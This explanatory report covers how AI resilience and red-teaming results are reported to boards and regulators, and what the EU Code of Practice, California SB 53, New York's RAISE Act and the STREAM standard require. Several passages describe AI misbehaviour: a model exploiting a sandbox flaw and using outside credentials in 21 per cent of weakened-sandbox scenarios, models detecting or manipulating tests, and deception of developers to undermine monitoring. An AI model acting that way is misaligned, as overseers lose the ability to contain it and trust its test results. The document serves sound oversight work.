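# Reporting AI system resilience to executives and regulators: what the reports should contain and how they are used

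## What a resilience report is and who reads it

An AI resilience report describes how an AI system held up when people deliberately attacked it, and is written for readers who did not run the tests. Companies that build large AI models write these reports, as do banks, insurers and other firms that run part of their business on a model bought from someone else. The readers are mostly executives, company directors and public regulators, who all have to make decisions based on the results, though few of them could repeat the tests.

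The system being tested usually includes more than a model. A chatbot or an automated agent combines one or more models with ordinary software, such as databases, login pages, content filters and connections to other programs, and an attacker can target any of these parts.

### Resilience, security and robustness

Resilience is how well a system resists attack, limits the damage when an attack succeeds, and recovers afterwards. Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Security, in the everyday sense, means keeping intruders out of the assistant and the data behind it. Robustness means answering correctly when a customer misspells words or asks something the designers did not foresee. Resilience also covers what happens after someone tricks the assistant into revealing another customer's balance: how many balances leak, how soon staff notice,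 and whether the bank can switch the assistant off and still serve its customers.

Official documents use "resilience" less consistently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events, or at least "degrade safely and gracefully". It treats security as the broader term, which includes resilience as well as measures to avoid or block attacks. APRA and ASIC, Australia's two main financial regulators, apply the word to firms. Their paper on faster, AI-assisted attacks, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), focuses on whether a firm can make decisions, keep critical operations running and recover.

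A reader has to find out early whether "resilience" refers to the model, the system around it or the whole firm, because one can be resilient when another is not. For example, a model may be easy to trick but run inside a system that doesn't give it access to anything worth stealing.

### How the testing works

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The colour comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts this history and gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Testers write or generate requests meant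 to get the system to do something it should refuse, or plant instructions in material the system will read, and record what it does. The paper criticises most of this work for testing only the model and ignoring the system and the people around it.

Penetration testing is the established practice of trying to break into networks and applications. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a consultant's proposal that still lacks a field trial, distinguishes it from AI red teaming by what each tests and at what level of the organisation. It assigns penetration testing to the head of information security and AI red teaming to the technical and safety teams. It involves boards only in another kind of exercise, which tests the firm's oversight arrangements and the assumptions behind its strategy. Under this scheme, neither technical test produces results written for directors, so someone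 has to translate the findings for them.

Before attacking, testers need a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. For the bank's assistant, the attacker might be a fraudster with an ordinary customer login, a free afternoon and no inside knowledge, who wants other people's account details. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a threat model into a definition of success, the range of harmful requests of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If the attacker were a disgruntled employee instead, it would be a different test, even with the same prompts.

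The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that count as successful. A judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues call it, decides which attacks count. It may be a person, a script that looks for certain words, or another AI model. The judge only approximates the threat model's definition of success, often badly, and its mistakes directly affect the rate. Whether two such rates are comparable is a separate and harder question.

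Even an accurate rate can mislead. The business magazine Raconteur describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on 22 AI models, which newer ones have since replaced. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model produced some. Someone reporting these results could accurately write either that about 3 per cent of attempts succeeded or that every model failed at least once, but a board would react very differently to the two statements.

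A finding is one documented weakness, along with the evidence for it, its severity, the person responsible for fixing it and its current status. Severity is a rating of how much harm the weakness could do if someone exploited it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and it depends on more than the findings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, weighs the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards.

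### From test log to board paper

In one test at the bank, with figures invented for illustration, testers make 4,000 attempts on the assistant, and 60 of them extract another customer's details. The raw log records every request and response, the system's settings at the time and the judge's verdict. It is the only document in the reporting chain that a reader could use to check whether a recorded success was real.

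For the technical report, the testers sort the 60 successes and find that 52 are variations on one trick and 8 on another, which makes two findings. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe software that does much of this sorting automatically. It records each exchange, assigns a severity, matches the finding to published security frameworks and lets a reader move from the overall risk down to a single prompt. Their company, Dreadnode, sells the tool, so the claims about its speed deserve some caution, but being able to trace a finding back to the log is useful whoever builds the tool, because someone can then check a severity that looks wrong.

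This step usually removes the 3,940 failures, including near misses, and the cases where the judge could have gone either way. It often removes the testers' instructions too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected what testers drew out of a model about as much as the choice of model did. If the bank told its testers to look for leaked balances, the report may contain no evidence about fraudulent transfers, and a reader who never sees the instructions may take that absence as a good sign.

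The board summary is a short version of the report for directors and senior executives. The bank's might be a few lines reporting that testers found two weaknesses, the serious one has been repaired, the other is due for repair by March, and the remaining risk is within the agreed limit. It leaves out the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the evidence. It also tends to leave out the testers' doubts, and a director cannot tell from it whether the testers worked for an afternoon or a month.

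The report for regulators is based on the technical report and is normally confidential and fuller than the summary. It keeps the methods, scope and reasoning but omits material that has no bearing on the firm's duties. The firm may also withhold working attack prompts because they could be misused. Firms remove more from any version they make public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Risk Report in February 2026 with an entire appendix redacted. Preparing each version also takes time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company's August 2026 edition covers events only up to July 15, and that a month has become a long time in this field.

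Not everyone agrees that directors should get only a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, would give the full audit report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and give everyone else a redacted or summarised version. There is some evidence that relying on summaries does harm. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that boards relied too heavily on summaries and vendors' presentations, without looking hard enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour (APRA, 2026).

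### The readers and their decisions

An executive decides whether to release the system, how much to spend on defending it and which repairs come first. A success rate helps little with these decisions. The executive needs to know what an attacker would gain, what the repair costs, who is responsible for it, and whether the attack still works afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues also want firms to check that a fix has not introduced a new problem. When no repair exists, the money has to go on containment, such as fewer permissions for the assistant, closer monitoring or a way to run the service without it. For release, the executive also needs a limit fixed in advance. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level until further safeguards bring it down.

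A board decides first whether to believe the managers who describe the residual risk, and then whether to accept it. To accept a risk, directors need to know what harm could still happen, how likely it is, how that compares with the limit they set, and what would change their decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the company records why it accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. For the bank, one such condition would be the supplier replacing the underlying model.

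To decide whether to believe management, directors need to know who chose the report's scope, who ran the tests, and who could change the text before it reached them. Janssen would let management correct factual errors but not delete or soften a finding, and would keep management's response separate from the testers' report. APRA and ASIC pair typical board questions with the evidence that would answer them. If directors ask whether the firm has made its shutdown and recovery decisions ahead of an incident, records of crisis exercises and tested escalation routes are better evidence than a policy document.

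Boards can act on what they read. OpenAI (2025) states that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee formally requested a delay twice and many other times asked for more data before its final review. These requests suggest that the material the committee first received often lacked something it needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk the company's model adds to what already exists.

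A regulator decides whether the firm has met its duties and whether to ask further questions. Laws and codes fix part of what a regulator receives, but the decision to ask more depends on how openly the firm has described the limits of its own testing. The list in *Frontier AI Auditing* suits this reader well. It covers the scope, the level of assurance, the limitations of the work, the reasoning behind each conclusion and any reservations the auditor had. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* adds the testers' instructions, or a description of them where the exact wording would be risky to share. A regulator needs one or the other to interpret the headline figure.

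### What cyber security has worked out, and where AI differs

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI testers should adopt the reporting habits that testers of ordinary software have developed over decades. A cyber red team first agrees rules of engagement with its host organisation, covering the scope, the threat model, legal protection for the testers and the reports or demonstrations they will hand over. The team must then demonstrate any weakness it finds and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host must work with the team on a remedy. They also decide which of them will tell other affected parties, under a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

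Sinha and colleagues find little of this in AI red teaming. They compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. The AI papers do not report the preparatory stage when a team would settle scope and threat model, and none of the cyber papers describes an attack on an AI component. Published papers are not client reports, so AI teams may well do more of this in private than they describe in papers. The paper also gives an example of poor coordination, in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

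Some researchers argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and rules. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the distinction and take the easiest way in. This is a good argument about who should do the testing, but it is less useful for deciding what testers should report, because several software reporting practices rely on assumptions that do not hold for AI.

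Many AI weaknesses have no known fix, whereas a software flaw often comes from an isolated mistake that a small code change can correct. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying images subtly altered to fool a classifier, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues propose reporting the general class of weakness separately from each specific attack, much as existing catalogues of software flaws do. Directors would then see that the class stays open while individual attacks under it come and go, which a status column with only "open" and "closed" hides.

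A test of an AI system may not give the same result twice, because the model can answer the same request differently on each run. An attack that fails once may succeed on the tenth try, so a single refusal is weak evidence of resilience. The system also changes after the report is written, sometimes because a supplier updates the model. APRA found firms relying on sample checks at a single moment, which it considers ill suited to models that adapt and degrade over time, and few of them had continuous monitoring. A resilience report on an AI system therefore needs a date, a model version and a statement of what change would make it out of date.

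No list of an AI system's flaws is complete. The same is true of other software, but engineers can read its code, while nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour from its internals in the same way. OpenAI treats the capabilities it draws out in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do. Models may also come to recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not guarantee that the company will keep meeting its own standard on sabotage by AI systems, because the technology may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

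### Four views of a good report

People in the field disagree about what a report should mainly consist of. Sellers of testing tools, such as Dreadnode, want measured results. So do researchers like Chouldechova and colleagues, who set strict conditions on what can be concluded from the numbers. Anthropic asks developers for a reasoned argument that a stated harm will not become significantly more likely. Financial supervisors such as APRA would rather fit AI into firms' existing assurance, with risk and audit staff checking systems against recognised control frameworks. Advocates of third-party auditing want people outside the company to test the system or examine the evidence, and to share at least a summary of their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes one of the fullest cases for this approach.

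Firms can combine approaches. OpenAI's framework includes both measurable risk tiers and a written justification, and the company uses outside evaluations to help judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

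## What the law already requires in a report

The law already requires some companies to include certain information in their reports, but most organisations that test AI systems have no such duty. The bank with the customer assistant answers to its financial supervisor, but the reporting rules for advanced AI apply to the company that developed the underlying model. Those rules come from the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, a California statute known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which could apply to the bank if it built its own tool for deciding who gets a loan, though not before December 2027.

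### The EU Code and who it binds

The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

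The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that turns these duties into specific steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the part on testing and reporting. While drafting it, the chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The Code binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Other providers of such models must still comply with Article 55, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show this through other appropriate methods. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

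Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company has met its legal duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator need not treat a company as compliant just because it followed the Code. However, the regulation adds that providers should be able to rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Companies that do not sign may still have their reports compared with the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations well beyond Europe.

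### What goes into a Model Report

Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measures 7.1 to 7.7 of the Code set out what the report must contain and when it is due.

In part of the report, the company describes how it built the model, how people use it, which versions exist and how those versions differ in risk. It also provides the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and lists the topics the model should refuse to help with.

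The company must then justify releasing the model. Under Measure 7.2, it must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model gives little help to people attacking a power grid because a filter blocks the relevant requests. That argument would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way past the filter. The explanation must include the safety margin, which is the allowance made for tests that missed something, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers might defeat. The company must also describe how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

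Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The report must give all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and for each evaluation:

- how the company ran it, and with which tests and tasks
- how the company scored it
- how the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities
- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where that applies

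These details would let a reader look for many of the weaknesses that an attack success rate alone doesn't show, such as an unreliable judge or attacks made with little effort. The company must also estimate each risk and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out. The AI Office can then see how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

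The company is the first to decide which results are relevant, and a reader of the report may not notice that one is missing. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conduct under it for at least ten years after release, and to give it to the AI Office if asked.

They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help readers interpret the results independently. Five is very few for an attack test. At the success rate in the bank example, 60 in 4,000, five random exchanges would contain no successful attack about 93 per cent of the time. The AI Office would need about 200 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The company must also add any exchanges that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and must supply a sufficiently large random sample, but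 only if the AI Office asks for one.

The report has to state which attackers the company's security should stop. Under the Code, these must at a minimum include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start without access to the company. This requirement covers attackers who break into the company's systems or steal the model, not someone who tricks a chatbot through its ordinary interface. For misuse tests, the Code requires evaluators to match the skills of the attackers relevant to the scenario, but the company has to work out who those attackers are.

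Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no outsider evaluated the model, the company must justify that. It can do so by showing that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or that a proper search found nobody qualified. Measure 7.5 requires the report to cover developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

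All of this concerns the model. The Code does tell companies to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into. Even so, a thorough Model Report may contain little about how well the bank's assistant protects account balances.

### Updates, delays and redactions

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For example, a condition named in the report may have been met, the model may have gained new tools, or there may have been a serious incident or near miss. Better testing methods may also have cast doubt on the earlier results. When a deliberate change to the model makes an update necessary, the company must finish updating the report before it releases the change.

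Companies must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this regular update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company identified.

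The exception for unchanged models suits resilience reporting poorly, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. A new attack could still trigger an update if it showed that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, but the company would first have to notice the attack and accept that it mattered.

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and to later updates within five business days of confirming them. Measure 7.7 allows redactions to these only where national security law requires them. A company therefore can't withhold a passage from the AI Office just because it contains a trade secret, although EU law obliges the Office to protect confidential information. The company also publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove from the summary sensitive commercial details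 and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

A company may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report needs only the justification for release and the information about the wider risk picture. For about three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have a company's argument for releasing a model that is already on the market, but not the test results that support that argument.

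### How good the tests have to be

Under the Code, evaluations need internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate within the test, and external validity, meaning that they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it. Other researchers should also be able to reproduce the results. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires adequate access for testers, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

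Each signatory to the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could report the same scores, reach opposite decisions about release and both comply with the Code. For the main risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, the criteria must use measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.

### Reporting incidents in Europe

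Incident reports are an important check on pre-release tests, which can only suggest how a model will hold up against real attackers. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed.

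The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can submit the root cause analysis later. That analysis must describe the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, which a tester would need to know to repeat the attack. The company provides further reports at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

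### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Models trained with less computing are excluded, however capable they are. Most of the reporting duties fall on large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

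The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model's role in the incident must also be one of a few kinds, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. If an attack made a frontier model reveal thousands of bank balances, that would be a serious failure of resilience, but it would probably fall well short of this definition.

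Under section 22757.12, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report containing basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

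These are only summaries. Unlike the EU Code, the statute doesn't require the developer to explain how it ran or scored a test, provide samples, or state what would change its conclusion. Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

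A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Under section 22757.13, all frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law, but the office will publish anonymised incident totals each year from 2027.

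California defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. The EU Code gives the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due in five days. California also counts a model's deception of its developer to undermine monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. A red team could therefore find something alarming without creating any duty to report an incident.

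New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word, with essentially the same thresholds, published framework, transparency report and definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's law in several ways that matter to someone writing a report.

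New York's law differs most noticeably from California's in how quickly developers must report. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) that period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Summaries on internal use are due every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Large developers also file a statement about their ownership and contacts at least every two years.

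New York's law requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's equivalent passage. The new office can also add reporting requirements through regulation, so New York's minimum may rise without another vote by the legislature.

California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Both can also penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework. Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that commits to less in its framework has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York.

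Federal law could still displace some of these requirements. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

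### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are more relevant to ordinary companies. They cover AI in certain regulated products (listed in Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses (listed in Annex III), such as identifying people from their faces or judging whether they qualify for credit.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must be able to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence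 Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) interprets Articles 15 and 55 as requiring resilience, but finds legal shortcomings in both.

Article 15 requires much less disclosure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it measured that accuracy, in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require it to declare how often attacks succeed. A firm that buys a high-risk system could therefore find its error rate with ordinary customers in the instructions, but no figure for how it performs against fraudsters.

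Evidence about attacks belongs mainly in the technical documentation. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to prepare this file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the system complies. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including the cybersecurity measures, the testing procedures, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests recording the system's error rates and limits and the results of tests under difficult conditions. The law does not prescribe this checklist, which is the institute's interpretation of what would show compliance.

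Companies now have more time to prepare these files, because the 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because Article 15 does not define terms such as "appropriate" and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

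Systems already in use before these dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If the bank put its loan tool into service in November 2027, it might run the tool for years without Article 15 applying. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### The rules side by side

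| Rules | Who reports | To whom | What | When | Standard of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents; the public gets a summary where necessary | Justification for release, evaluation results, samples, outside reports; incident reports | By release, with up to 15 business days' delay; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Yes for testing; each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk |
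| AI Act Article 55, outside the Code | Other providers of such models | AI Office | Evidence of compliance by another method; serious incidents | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No detailed standard |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework, transparency report, summaries on internal use, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | No; companies must follow their own framework and not mislead |
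| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California, plus a statement on ownership and contacts | From 1 January 2027; incidents in 72 hours or 24 hours | No, but the office can add reporting rules |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Users, through the instructions; authorities that check compliance | Accuracy figures; technical documentation | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | An "appropriate" level, with technical standards delayed |

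None of these rules prescribes a board summary. The EU Code comes closest, since Measure 8.1 calls for someone to give the board or a similar body assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share with directors, at least every quarter, the safety concerns that employees raise through an anonymous internal channel and the company's responses. A complaint need not go to a director who is its subject. The law has no equivalent rule for test results, so a director could regularly receive employees' concerns about a model without ever seeing how it performed under attack.

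## The view that reports should give measured results

Most organisations are legally free to choose how they describe their test results. People who favour measurement think a resilience report should consist mainly of numbers, with enough detail about each test for a reader to judge what the numbers mean.

### The case for numbers

Numbers let a reader see how a system changes over time. When Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos 5.1, it mentioned that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment that limits which files and networks a model can reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a reader could not tell whether the model did such things once in a hundred tests or once in five. Anthropic later published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, in which Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside it in 21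 per cent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A board can track that rate from one model to the next, which it can't do with a description of a single incident, however accurate.

A company can also decide in advance what result would stop a release. Suppose the bank decides not to launch its assistant if more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to extract another customer's details succeed. The 60 successes in 4,000 attempts equal 15 in 1,000, so the assistant fails. A manager who still wants to launch has to argue openly for a looser limit.

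Outsiders can also use a threshold to challenge a company's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold of doubling the pace of progress in AI research. The estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.62 to 2.28. thezvi points out that nobody can rule out a doubling on those figures. A day after the release, Anthropic said that the threshold had been met after all, based on what it expected from future models. The dispute suggests that a company should also decide in advance whether the central estimate or the top of the range has to stay below the limit.

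Without a threshold to compare them with, even precise numbers are little help in reaching a conclusion. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. thezvi asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

Numbers also make it harder to rely on vague reassurance. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on another of its models. A director who reads only that phrase can't tell how often either set of safeguards fails.

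Finally, other people can repeat a measurement if they know how the company made it, which is useful when the company has a commercial interest in the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the examples of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Medicine now has a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, and their paper proposes something similar for AI.

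### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers the public documents, usually called system cards, that developers release with new models. These are separate from the confidential Model Reports that the EU Code requires. Eight researchers wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version deals with benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

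The STREAM standard has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement or one point for meeting the fuller one. A company gets credit only for information in the system card, not for details in another paper. The score covers only the reporting, so a company could run a poor test and still score well if it gave readers enough information to see that the test was poor.

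The first group of criteria connects the test to a threat. The company states which ability the test measures and what sort of attacker it has in mind, such as, in one of the paper's examples, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The company explains which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In another example, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a test of solving laboratory problems. A model that scores lower is judged not to have expert-level skill, and one that scores higher is tested further. The company must also print at least one sample question with an answer, because readers can often judge a test's difficulty better from one question than from a description.

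The next group covers how the company built and graded the test. The company gives the number of questions, how it selected them if it used only some, and any changes it made to the method recommended by the test's designers. It also says who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. If people graded the answers, a reader needs to know their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the company names that model, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can favour answers from models of their own family.

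Three criteria concern elicitation, which is how testers try to draw out a model's full ability. To meet them, the company identifies the exact version it tested, the safeguards that were active and the techniques the testers used. These details matter because a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort, or that a safeguard blocked answers a determined user could still get.

The company reports the average or maximum score, the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under different conditions. It compares the scores with those of people who took the same test, and describes how it recruited these people. If it has no human scores, it explains why and offers another comparison.

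In the last group, the company explains how the evidence supports its conclusions, what would prove them wrong and how it expects models to perform in the near future. It also states how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements. Directors would find these last two items especially useful.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of this information could help an attacker. STREAM lets companies black out parts of a sample question, as long as a reader can still see how hard the task is. The paper's example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the number of steps and their approximate length.

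A company that has to leave out a detail entirely can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. It then loses no points for the omission. The bank could likewise give a working attack prompt to an outside tester, who would confirm in writing that the prompt worked before the repair and failed afterwards. Readers would still want to know exactly what the outsider saw, since a general statement of confidence would bring back the vagueness that the standard is meant to remove.

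### How system cards measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the standard: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three discussed the grades and sent them to the companies for comment.

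They assessed the cards on 23 criteria, the most that can apply to any one test because some of the 28 are alternatives. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one card, and eight of those were met fully. No card met the other seven, even partly. None of the companies printed a sample question, gave full details of how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong.

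Reporting on individual tests usually met far fewer criteria than this combined best. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. For its best-reported test, the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

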